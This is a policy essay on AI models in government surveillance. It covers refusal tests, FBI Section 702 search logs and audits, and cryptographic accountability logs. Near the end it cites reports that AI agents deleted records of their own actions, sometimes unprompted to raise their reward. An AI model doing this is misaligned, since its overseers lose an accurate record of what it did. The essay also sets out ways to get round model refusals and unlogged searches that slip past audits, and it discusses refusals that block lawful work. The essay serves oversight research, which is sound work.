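Models were therefore more cautious when more people stood to lose, but on average they still gave some help with most attempts to take power from a society. Individual models refused between 1 and 35 percent of power-shifting requests. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that a model would refuse to help it take power roughly doubled, which could matter as agencies have one model assign work to another. Martorell and colleagues also swapped the nationalities of the user and the target. Models were more willing to help weaken a target on the American side than one on the Chinese side, but the refusal rates differed by less than two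 percentage points. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the same models might refuse more or less often in normal use.

Tests of surveillance requests on a consumer product had similar results. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) typed 55 plain requests into ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026 and got substantive help with 33 (60 percent). One request was for the technical specifications of a covert audio network in an apartment. Some answers began with a refusal but then gave detailed instructions or working code. Hussain developed the requests partly by trying them on ChatGPT, and some resemble ordinary engineering work, so 60 percent is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general.

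These rates also understate what a persistent analyst can get. The analyst needs only one success, and no one outside has to hear about the failures. If a model refuses a job 90 percent of the time and each new wording is an independent attempt, ten wordings give the analyst a 65 percent chance that the model will comply at least once. In practice the attempts are not independent. A model that recognises the job may refuse all ten, but the analyst can also learn from each refusal which words to remove.

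None of these tests covered a model built for classified work. In his post on Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak of OpenAI calls on companies to measure the risk of mass surveillance as they do the risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks. A useful test would give the model simulated data from data brokers, the agency's own system prompt, and tasks spread over several days.

### What a model cannot know

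A purchased location record typically identifies a phone by an advertising code and does not include the owner's nationality. A rule could treat a phone that spends most nights in the United States as belonging to a U.S. person. The model could check whether a phone meets that test, although the rule would protect a foreign spy living in Virginia and miss an American student in Lyon.

Barak's example of a tax agency staffed by AI is more difficult. The agency's leaders order audits of their political enemies, and each AI agent receives one taxpayer's file. An agent cannot tell that somebody chose this taxpayer for his politics. A human auditor who reads the news might work out what is happening, but a language model starts each task with no knowledge of the others.

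Suppose the agency audits 2,000 people, of whom 600 gave money to the opposition, when a random draw would have included about 100. The pattern is obvious in the full list but can't be seen in any single file. Every audit may even be correct, since some of the 600 probably made mistakes on their returns.

Suppliers and agencies could give models more information in several ways, each with limits:

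- **Verified documents.** A court could sign each order with a secret cryptographic key, and software beside the model could check the signature and compare the people in the order with those in the data. This would defeat an analyst who invents a warrant. It would not defeat an agency that controls the software, because an administrator could make it report a successful check. For purchased data there may be no order to verify, since agencies argue that they do not need one.
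- **Memory across tasks.** A model that keeps a record of earlier work could connect Monday's table of phone locations with Thursday's list of names. The agency could respond by using several accounts or by giving half the steps to another company's model. Such a memory would also mix secrets that intelligence agencies deliberately keep apart. In the tax example, the model would need to know each taxpayer's politics to notice the bias, and collecting that information would itself break the sample rule.
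- **A duty to ask for authority.** Before starting, the model could ask who approved the work and under what law, and the system could save the answer under the analyst's name. A rogue employee may hesitate to put a lie in writing. An agency whose lawyers have approved the profiles will simply paste in their memo, but investigators could later use that memo as evidence if they ever get to see it.

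### When refusals obstruct lawful work

Agencies also have ordinary reasons to want fewer refusals. Claude refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), for example. According to unnamed sources in *A 'Vibe Battle' Shattered Pentagon's Tie with Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's bioweapons protections effectively banned the word "pathogen" in prompts, and CDC staff needed weeks to get permission to bypass the ban. That account places the episode in early 2026, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates it to 2025.

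If a single word triggered the block, a separate filter was probably responsible, since a model trained to refuse usually responds to more than one word. A badly trained model can still make a similar mistake by refusing a request because of its subject, without considering its purpose. An inspector who asks a model to find out whether analysts have profiled protesters will use much the same words as the analysts did, so the model may refuse both requests and obstruct an inspection meant to protect the protesters.

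A version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, numbered P00003, requires work that includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". The contract, which The Intercept described on September 8, 2026, defines these as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". It does not specify which refusals the department wanted to reduce.

OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the signed contract contained this wording. OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said that the company had rejected it in an early draft and that the department had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

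The government's handling of the released document leaves some doubt about whether it was only a draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages is marked as a draft. A separate paper that both sides signed on February 6 shows that OpenAI agreed that day to some expanded version of P00003. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the released document was the signed one, withdrew this within hours, and days later said that it was not the final version and promised the correct one without giving a date. The February 27 contract update has a section on Mission Models with the same heading, but the government redacted all of its text. OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be true, but the draft still shows what the department asked for.

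Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean a model that will summarise a captured bomb manual, a task military analysts plainly need done. A single refusal rate cannot distinguish between these two kinds of model. Suppose a model refuses 200 of an agency's 10,000 requests, of which 195 were legitimate work and five were for profiles of protesters. A contract that rewards the supplier for having the fewest refusals encourages it to remove all 200. A better contract would limit refusals of legitimate work and separately require the model to keep refusing a list of forbidden tasks.

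### Models that obey the law

Two proposals from 2025 would base refusals on something broader than a company's list. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should serve their users only within the law. It proposes that lawmakers place legal duties directly on AI agents, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would then refuse an illegal order much as a conscientious official should. Current models can read and apply laws in ordinary language, so statutes would not have to be translated into computer code, as earlier scholars had imagined.

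Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire and clerks can refuse to process orders, but a leader who replaces them with AI systems loyal only to him no longer needs their cooperation. They recommend oversight of powerful systems by more than one body, and rules against AI assistance with coups that also apply to heads of government and company executives. Stix and colleagues describe a related danger inside AI companies, where a few people could use unreleased models to gain power before outsiders notice.

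Neither proposal clearly stops the protest profiles. Current law may allow an agency to analyse data it has bought, so a law-following model might compile them. The result depends on whose reading of the law the model follows. If it follows the agency's lawyers, it will refuse little that the agency wants. If it follows its own reading, the company that trained it has in effect decided a question that the courts have left open. A sensible compromise would have the model refuse clear violations of statutes and court rulings, and ask for written authority in disputed cases. That would block a warrantless wiretap but probably not the profiles.

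A rule against helping to seize power has a similar gap. A model could recognise that a request for a plan to arrest opposition legislators before a vote breaks the rule, but it might not be able to tell whether a request for a list of protesters does. The list might lead only to a few more police at a march, or it might be the first step towards mass arrests.

Training models to respect rules can also make them refuse to help people get around unjust ones. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models often refuse even when they recognise that a rule is unjust or illegitimate. If a hostile leadership turned its wishes into regulations, such a model might decline to help citizens resist them.

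### The objection that elected officials should decide

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, called the company's limits undemocratic and said no company may "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*. Quartz's *Claude would 'pollute' the Pentagon's supply chain, a top official says* (2026) reports that he later objected to the model itself, telling CNBC that Claude would "pollute" the military's supply chain.

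When a model refuses a task, it does not overrule the official, who can still give the work to staff or to another program. Democracies also expect soldiers and civil servants to refuse plainly illegal orders. But a widely used model refuses in every office at once, under a rule that a company wrote, whereas a clerk who refuses is one of thousands, and the next may decide differently. As an agency relies on the model for more of its work, the model's refusals come closer to giving the company a veto over what the agency does.

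But voters never agreed to replace staff who might resist an order with a model that never refuses. Hall presents both sides and argues that models should at least be able to recognise what they are helping to build, and that democratic institutions should decide when models act on it. Congress could also pass the sample rule, which would answer Michael's argument on its own terms. The model would then be enforcing a decision of elected legislators, and a company would have no special say in it.

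### How a government could remove the refusals

The government could get around a model's refusals by ordering the supplier to train a new version that refuses less. This is an ordinary product change, which Anthropic has already made for Claude Gov.

Switching models may be easier. Refusal rates vary so widely that an agency with several models on its network can try the protest job on each and use one that complies. Grok's developer, xAI, already supplies the Pentagon. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, which resisted none of the scenarios in the later round of Hall's test. A weaker model would probably make more mistakes in the profiles, however.

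Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it to stop refusing. An agency without the weights can still try to get around refusals by editing the system prompt, dividing up the task or repeatedly rewording the request.

An agency can easily keep a model's refusals secret. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can find and count deleted social media posts, but only the user sees a refusal. On a classified network, a model could refuse the same request to surveil protesters fifty times without any judge or legislator learning that someone had asked. Recording refusals and sending them to an outside overseer would change this, and the record would be valuable even if a later attempt succeeded.

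The government can also act against the rule itself, either by excluding a supplier over restrictions built into its model, as the D.C. Circuit allowed in September, or by changing the law that a law-following model obeys. China already requires AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power. In tests of ten models, Liu and colleagues found that Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse a political request if it concerned China than if it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express opinions, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. The tests cannot prove that regulation caused this pattern, but they show that refusals can protect a state from its citizens as well as citizens from the state. A government with the power to write the rules could make models refuse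 to help people organise protests.

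## FBI searches of intercepted communications: usage logs under outside review

People outside a classified network can learn what an analyst asked a model to do only if a log records the request and one of them reads the log. The longest public test of such logging comes from the FBI, whose staff can search communications intercepted under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. These staff are privileged users, like the analyst who wants profiles of several thousand likely protesters. Justice Department lawyers have audited the FBI searches for more than a decade, and the government has released several court rulings on what the auditors found.

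In 2008 Congress passed Section 702, which let the government make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. The government had about 349,823 such targets in 2025, according to the annual statistics of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026). When a target emails an American, the American's messages end up in the database too. The FBI receives material only on targets relevant to its full national security investigations. These were about 3 percent of all targets in 2025, but that still includes more than 10,000 people and everyone who corresponded with them.

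FBI staff can search these intercepted communications for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. They need specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence, and they must design the search to avoid retrieving much else. Between 1,500 and 2,500 staff ran searches in the year to April 2025, according to *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), a report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

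### From a search to a report to Congress

Under the rules in force since 2024, a search about an American goes through these steps:

1. The employee chooses to include Section 702 data and marks whether the search term belongs to a U.S. person.
2. If it does, the employee writes down why the search should find foreign intelligence, and an FBI lawyer approves it in advance. The law would also accept a supervisor's approval, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that the FBI has decided for now not to allow this for certain searches.
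3. The system saves the term, the label and the written reason.
4. The FBI's internal auditors review the search. So do lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, who have 180 days to do it.
5. The division reports every violation it finds to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of 11 federal judges who work mostly in secret. Congress gets reports twice a year.
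6. Once a year, the court decides whether the programme may continue. It looks at the record of violations and can limit the programme or end it.

The court does not read the log itself. It learns about violations mainly from the Justice Department, whose head is a presidential appointee.

### Protesters, donors and members of Congress

Most of these steps exist because earlier versions failed. From about 2016, the division's lawyers found more and more improper searches, many due to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the rules. Staff often ran batch jobs, which search for a long list of people under a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. The FBI also did not keep written reasons for its searches about Americans, although the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center did. In October 2018, the court ruled that the FBI's practices violated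 both the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

The FBI began recording reasons for searches in 2019, but the violations continued. In 2020 and 2021 the division reported a batch search for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, and another for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. FBI staff had also searched for members of Congress and for people suspected of involvement in the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. In each case they lacked specific facts suggesting that the search would find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

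The donor search resembles the protest profiles because one person triggered a check on thousands of people over their politics. Auditors outside the FBI could find the search because the system had logged it. But the log did not prevent it, and at that time no lawyer had to approve a batch search beforehand.

At first, staff could log their reason for a search by picking it from a drop-down list, and the court doubted that a stock phrase amounted to a statement of facts. The FBI replaced the list with a free-text box in the autumn of 2021. Auditors also found more than 60,000 wrongly labelled searches in 2021, over 90 percent of which were about Americans but had been marked as being about somebody else. Such searches could bypass the extra protections for Americans.

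The judges also doubted the Justice Department's report that the FBI had run no searches about Americans purely for evidence of a crime in a three-month period, saying that this "strains credulity". A reviewer who knows what normal use looks like can notice when entries are missing from a log, as well as when an entry shows improper use.

### How much of the fall in searches is real

| Year to the end of November | Searches about Americans | What the FBI counted |
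|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Every search, including repeats |
| 2022 | About 204,000 | Every search, including repeats |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Each search term once |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Each search term once |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Each search term once |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Each search term once |

The first two totals come from *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article that attributes them to ODNI. The second figure for 2022 comes from ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, and the later figures come from its annual statistics. Removing repeats cut the 2022 total by about 41 percent, a change in counting and not in what the FBI did. Between years counted the same way, searches fell by 94 percent from 2021 to 2022 and by another 94 percent from 2022 to 2025.

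Much of the first drop came from a change in the software. Until mid-2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so staff often searched intercepted messages without knowing it. The FBI reversed the default in June and August 2021. As a result, searches returned far fewer Americans' messages, though this isn't evidence that staff had become more careful.

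Batch searches exaggerate changes in the FBI's count of searches about Americans. If one name in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50. In June 2021 it began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more, and the 2024 law extended this to all batches. If the approval rules led to fewer batches, the count would fall by more than the number of Americans no longer searched for.

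Violations also seem to have fallen. *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that 98.5 percent of searches about Americans followed the rules between April and November 2024. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reached a similar conclusion, and found that most remaining violations were slips such as typing errors. It relied on the National Security Division's judgements and did not check individual searches itself.

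Some of the fall in searches may be harmful. FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried that staff were skipping searches they ought to run, and the board's staff list paperwork, audit fatigue and fear of punishment among the possible causes. If logging AI use involved heavy paperwork, analysts could likewise return to slower tools or turn to tools without a log.

One category of searches, those involving political, media or religious groups or prominent people in them, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The increase could be innocent, because the FBI might search for a politician's name to find out whether foreign hackers had targeted him. A compliance rate cannot show whether it is, so someone outside the FBI needs to read the written reasons for the searches.

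### How the NSA caught analysts who spied on partners

In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, wrote to Senator Charles Grassley about 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused interception systems. Several employees had spied on current or former partners.

One member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to an American former girlfriend on his first day with access. An audit found the searches four days later. Another employee listened to foreign women's phone calls for about five years, and the NSA investigated only after one of the women told a government colleague that she suspected him. Other employees confessed, some during polygraph tests.

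Twelve cases in a decade could mean that misuse was rare or that the NSA missed most of it. Detection relied on confessions and a victim's suspicion, so the second explanation is hard to dismiss. The four-day case shows that a log can work well against a rogue employee when somebody reads it promptly.

### Searches that left no record

In April 2024 Congress wrote the approval and audit rules into law. Four months later, Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI had a "filtering" tool whose searches nobody counted or tracked, according to a summary by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance rules.

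The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog that takes a more favourable view, describes the tool as a dropdown menu for narrowing a search. An employee might pull up everything from a foreign target, which needs no special approval, and then use the menu to show only that target's messages with one American. The defence is that the employee could already see all of those messages. But a target may write to hundreds of people, and picking out one American has much the same effect as searching for that person's name.

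Goitein (2026), in testimony to Congress for the Brennan Center, points out that these searches lacked both the lawyer's approval and the written reason that the law requires. Nobody knows how many there were or how many broke the rules. The 98.5 percent compliance rate therefore covers only the searches the FBI recorded, and the drop to 5,518 in 2024 may partly reflect staff using the filter instead.

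The problem seems to have continued after it was discovered. The court issued an opinion on March 17, 2026. According to Wyden (2026), a letter from Senator Ron Wyden to his colleagues, the opinion describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. The Daily Caller News Foundation relays a *New York Times* report, based on an unnamed source, that the court barred the FBI, CIA and NSA from using such filters. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish the opinion by May 15, but it refused.

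Other FBI work gets less oversight. For "assessments", early inquiries that agents can open without evidence of a crime, the FBI relies on staff to report their own violations. GAO (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, notes that the FBI thinks self-reporting probably undercounts violations. The Justice Department visits each field office only about every four years to check a sample.

### What an audit sample can find

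Suppose auditors cannot read every search, so they pick 300 at random. If 1 percent of all searches are improper, the auditors have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one improper search. That chance is about the same whether the log has 10,000 entries or a million.

This is true only if the log contains every search. If staff run 10,000 searches, 100 of them improper, and run 80 of the improper ones through an unlogged tool, only 20 of the 9,920 logged searches are improper. A sample of the same size then has about a 45 percent chance of including one. If staff run all 100 through the unlogged tool, the auditors find no improper searches and report perfect compliance.

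Sampling is also likely to miss a few carefully chosen abuses. If only ten of 10,000 searches are improper, a sample of 300 has about a 26 percent chance of including any of them. The National Security Division avoids this problem by reviewing every search that the FBI labels as being about an American. It can do that for several thousand searches a year, but could hardly have done it for 3.4 million.

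Batches of searches are easier to find than individual ones. If a log of 3.4 million searches includes 19,000 for one campaign's donors, a random sample of 300 entries will contain at least one donor about 81 percent of the time. But the auditor would see only a name and the reason given for the search, so each entry has to identify its batch, or the auditor may never discover the other 18,999.

### Weaker overseers and a lapsed law

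The FBI set up an Office of Internal Auditing in 2020 after repeated violations. The office consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 its staff learned that it would become part of the FBI's Inspection Division and lose its assistant director, who resigned the next month. The inspector general asked to interview Dan Bongino, then the FBI's deputy director, about his role in approving politically sensitive searches. Bongino declined, and the inspector general did not try to compel him because he had been deputy director for only a few weeks of the review period.

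In January 2025, President Trump forced out the three Democrats on the five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without enough members to vote. The board's April 2026 report, which is largely favourable to the programme, lists one board member and represents only the staff's views.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, after Congress twice postponed an April deadline. Collection has continued because the surveillance court approved another year of it in March, and such orders legally remain in effect until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the old rules and the court's oversight still apply to surveillance under those orders.

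The orders expire on March 17, 2027. Sledge (2026) reported on November 20, in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress begins in January. One option was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms.

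### What a log of AI use would have to record

The FBI's rules depend on somebody typing an American's name or number. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains how a language model gets around those rules. An analyst can ask who is organising a protest, and the model can pick out a person whose messages never contain the word "protest". Because nobody has entered that person's name, nothing triggers the labelling, legal review or audit. The model can also identify an anonymised American in an intelligence report without the formal request that would normally leave a record.

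An AI log would therefore have to record what comes out of the model as well as what goes in:

| Field | What to record | What it helps a reviewer see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The person, unit and account, even when software sends the request | One job split among several accounts |
| Authority | The law, the case, the approving lawyer and a reason in the user's own words | Whether the stated purpose fits the work |
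| Request | The prompt, the system prompt and any attached files | What the model was told about the job |
| Model | The version, plus any refusal or classifier warning | Repeated attempts to get past a refusal |
| Data | Each dataset the model read and how the agency obtained it | Use of purchased or intercepted records |
| People | How many people the answer identifies, and how many are presumed Americans | Bulk profiling without typed names |
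| Actions | Every search, program and file transfer, with a job number | What an automated job actually did |
| Destination | Where the answer went | Profiles copied into another system |

The "people" field would replace the typed name as the trigger for extra checks. Because FBI staff mislabelled their searches so often, software would have to fill in the field, and it would also make mistakes. The log would also contain the profiles, so a thief or a hostile official could use it as a list of targets. One precaution is to lock the answers and let reviewers open them only after recording a reason.

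AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, make the log much longer. A single prompt asking for 5,000 protest profiles might lead to four lookups per person, or 20,000 actions. An auditor who samples one of them might see only a request for the overnight location of a phone identified by a number, which looks harmless. Each log entry should therefore include the job number and the number of the action that caused it, so that the auditor can trace it back to the prompt. If an agency runs 200 such jobs a day, a small team can read the 200 prompts and the reasons given for them, but not the four million actions. Auditors could search the actions with their own model, provided that the agency does not configure it.

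The FBI's batch rule suggests requiring a written reason and a lawyer's approval for the whole job if any step concerns an American. An AI agent may not reach Americans' records until halfway through, so the system would have to pause the job at that point. It could also pause when the number of people identified passes a limit. These pauses would slow legitimate work, and agencies would need to adjust the limit as they learned how often it stopped ordinary investigations.

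Someone must then review the log. Supervisors can catch a rogue employee, and Justice Department lawyers can catch an agency that has misunderstood or stretched its powers. Both work for the executive branch, so neither is a strong check on political leaders who want the abuse to happen. To check those leaders, a court and cleared congressional staff would need their own copy of the log, updated as entries are made, and the right to choose which entries to examine. The supplier does not need to see the log, so this arrangement avoids the accusation of interference that Anthropic faced.

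### Bills before Congress in 2026

A mid-2026 Just Security article found that Congress had not addressed the use of AI in Section 702 surveillance and that any analysis by the court remained classified. The Brennan Center supports the Government Surveillance Reform Act, a pending bipartisan bill, but the article argues that lawmakers must also address language models. It calls on Congress to make agencies disclose how their models perform and show that the search rules still work when analysts use the models. That would be a useful first step, but it would not require agencies to log each use.

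The Congressional Research Service describes two other bills. H.R. 8035 would extend Section 702 unchanged. S. 3893 would require a warrant to search the data using terms about Americans, and would narrow the range of companies that must hand over communications. Neither description includes a requirement to log AI use. A warrant rule tied to search terms would also have the same weakness as the current rules, because an analyst can ask a model about protest organisers without typing a term about any particular American.

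A presidential policy could require logs sooner. According to Just Security, the administration was due to issue a framework for AI safeguards in national security in September 2026. But the next president could withdraw such a policy as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's.

### Ways around the log

The government keeps the log of searches itself, and the phone and internet companies that provide the messages have no part in it. Threatening or replacing those companies would therefore achieve little here.

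An agency can instead work with data that has weaker rules. Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering, allows bulk collection abroad with no court involved. The FBI has no specific rules for searching that material for Americans and needs only a "valid purpose". The agency could also use purchased data. An AI log would have to cover the model's use across every dataset, because a log attached to one database doesn't record what the analyst does in others.

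The filter tool shows how a log can miss searches even when no one deletes a record. Someone adds a feature, the logging software does not count its use as a search, and the totals look better. Cryptography can expose later changes to an entry but not a search that the system never logged. Preventing such gaps would require a model that cannot run unless the log is working.

Secrecy has already weakened the review. Members of Congress could read about the March 2026 opinion in a secure room but could not tell voters what was in it during the debate over renewing the law. The same problem would arise with an AI log unless the law also required publication of basic figures, such as how many Americans the models had profiled.

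A government can also change the rules by letting them expire. Without a new law, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target after March 2027, which is stricter than Section 702. But on June 6 the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order to fill the gap. Surveillance under such an order could continue without the court's annual review or the audits that Congress required in 2024.

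## The AUDIT system: cryptographic records of secret orders

The FBI's search log is secret, so voters have to trust the few officials who review it. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, proposed a way for the public to check a secret record without reading it. In their system, AUDIT, officials publish codes that would reveal any later change to a secret document, and mathematical proofs that the document follows a rule. A similar system for AI could let outsiders confirm that an agency stayed below a limit on how many people it profiled, without seeing any prompts. But it would cover only the prompts that the agency recorded.

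### Court orders that stay sealed

AUDIT was designed for criminal investigations under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. An agency asks a federal judge for an order and takes it to a company such as Google, which either hands over a customer's data or contests the order. The judge often seals the order and forbids the company from telling the customer, because a suspect who learned of the order could destroy evidence. In 2016 Google received 27,850 such requests from U.S. law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. The public knows these figures only because Google chose to release them.

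Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled surveillance requests, wrote that temporary secrecy becomes permanent because judges forget to unseal orders. He also wrote that hardly anyone appeals, since the target doesn't know about the order, the company wants to avoid legal costs, and the agency fears a ruling that would restrict it in later cases. Smith proposed a public cover sheet for each order, listing the kind of data sought, the suspected crime and the length of the seal.

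A cover sheet would show that an order exists, but not whether the agency asked the company for what the judge had approved. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 and accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

### The cryptographic tools

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a document of any length. The widely used SHA-256 method always produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same document always gives the same hash, but changing "20 people" to "21 people" in it gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same SHA-256 hash.

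A plain hash can still reveal a secret to someone who guesses it. If a judge published the hash of a suspect's email address, the suspect could hash his own address and see that the two match. The judge therefore adds a long random string to the document before hashing it, and publishes the resulting hash, which is called a commitment. The commitment reveals nothing about the document, and it prevents the judge from later passing off a different document as the original. To open the commitment, the judge releases the document and the random string, called the opening key, so that anyone can recompute the hash and check it against the published one.

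An append-only ledger is a list that people can read and add to but cannot edit. If twelve courts each keep a copy, a clerk who deletes an entry from one copy cannot hide the deletion, because the other eleven copies still contain the entry.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and you want to convince a colour-blind friend that their colours differ. He hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. You then say whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is red. AUDIT uses a version that needs no back-and-forth, so an official can post one short proof for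 anyone to check later.

Multi-party computation lets several people calculate a result from their private numbers without showing each other the numbers. Suppose three judges want to know how many orders they issued in total. Each splits her number into three random parts that add up to it and sends one part to each of three courts.

| | Part sent to court A | Part sent to court B | Part sent to court C | Orders issued (secret) |
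|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 40 | −60 | 25 | 5 |
| Judge 2 | −12 | 30 | −9 | 9 |
| Judge 3 | 7 | 13 | −18 | 2 |
| Total | 35 | −17 | −2 | 16 |

Each court publishes only the total of its own column. The three totals add up to 16, and no court can work out how many orders any one judge issued.

### One order through the system

Suppose a prosecutor wants 30 days of emails from one Google account.

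1. The judge approves the order. She posts a commitment to it on the ledger, along with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency posts a commitment to its request, with a proof that the account in the request is the one in the judge's order. To make this proof it needs the judge's random string, which she includes in the sealed order.
3. Google checks the judge's signature and confirms that the request matches the agency's commitment. It hands over the emails and posts a commitment to what it supplied, with a proof that the order covers all of it.
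4. Anyone can check the proofs. An invalid one shows publicly that somebody did not follow the procedure.
5. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge for the order and check it against her commitment. She can refuse, but everyone can see that an order exists and that its seal has run out.
6. Once or twice a year, the courts use multi-party computation to publish totals, such as how many orders went to Google.

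The Brooklyn prosecutor could have forged a signature, but the forged order would not have matched any judge's commitment on the ledger, so no one could have produced a valid proof for it.

The second step links a request to a particular order. In a district with few orders, this link might reveal to a criminal gang that a local judge has just approved surveillance. The agency can instead prove that its request matches one of the last 1,000 orders without revealing which. Judges can also sign their entries with signatures that identify only the region of their court.

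The prototype implemented only part of the design. It could prove that an official knew what was in a commitment, that two commitments had the same content, or that one commitment matched another in a large set. These proofs are enough to show that the judge and the agency named the same account. Frankle and colleagues did not build the proof that Google supplied only the emails from the approved 30 days.

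| Task | Cost in the prototype |
|---|---|
| Storing one proof | 287 bytes, plus the commitments it refers to |
| Making a proof | From a few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that two commitments match | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 commitments | About a third of a second |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |

The United States has about 900 federal judges, so these computing demands are manageable. The addition is fast because each judge sends her parts to the twelve regional appeals courts, which do the joint calculation. When 300 judges computed the total directly with each other, it took nearly eight minutes. Counting the judges who had issued more than ten orders took much longer, tens of minutes in the larger tests. The tests ran every participant on a single computer with invented data, so the results do not include network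 delays or the work of installing the system in every courthouse.

The proofs also depend on a one-time setup that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that the Supreme Court, the courts' administrative office and bodies from other branches of government run the setup together. The setup is safe if at least one participant destroys its share of the numbers. If a government might control all of these bodies, someone outside that government should also take part.

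### A chain of four log entries

A ledger often links its entries by including each entry's hash in the next. Real systems use a method such as SHA-256, but the idea also works with arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the starting code is 100, and each entry's code comes from multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the number of people profiled, and keeping the last three digits.

| Entry | People profiled | Original code | Code if someone changes entry 2 to 5 people | Code if nobody records entry 2 |
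|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 703 | 703 | 703 |
| 2 | 4,812 | 733 | 926 | No entry |
| 3 | 1 | 132 | 483 | 922 |
| 4 | 8 | 932 | 389 | 462 |

If an administrator changes the second entry from 4,812 people to 5, its code no longer matches, and neither does any later code. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working chain of this kind for AI systems, built with SHA-256. A checking program recomputes the codes and reports the first mismatch, which here would be entry 2.

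The administrator could also recompute all the later codes. The new chain of 703, 926, 483 and 389 is consistent, so the checking program would report no errors. Only someone who already had the original final code, 932, could tell that the log had changed. A chain kept entirely inside the agency is therefore weak protection against tampering by the agency, so the agency has to send the latest code to outsiders regularly.

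Unlike SHA-256, the hand-worked arithmetic would also fail to reveal a change from 4,812 to 812, because both numbers give the same last three digits.

The last column shows the most serious problem. If the software never records the job on 4,812 people, the codes are 703, 922 and 462. All three are correct, so an outsider who receives 462 has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

### Entries that nobody writes

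Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot force a log to match what happened, so they rely on the several parties involved in surveillance to report one another. If an agency leaves out its entry, Google sees a request with no commitment and can tell the judge. The agency can likewise report Google for leaving out its own entry. If both stay silent, the system detects nothing, and the remaining safeguard they propose is the trial, where a judge can ask for the missing records before admitting the evidence.

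Neither check would catch an agency that profiles several thousand likely protesters with a model on its own network. The agency both sends the request and runs the machine that answers it, so no second party can report a missing entry. The agency may also never use the profiles in court.

Experiments with AI agents point to the same weakness. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers added 28 omissions and fabrications to the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The model itself may also remove entries. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) reports that agents have deleted records of their own actions when asked to, and also without being asked when doing so raised their reward.

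One solution is a trusted counter that numbers every request as it enters or leaves the model. If the log jumps from request 1 to request 3, an auditor knows that request 2 is missing. The administrator must not be able to tamper with the counter, which is one reason to build it into hardware.

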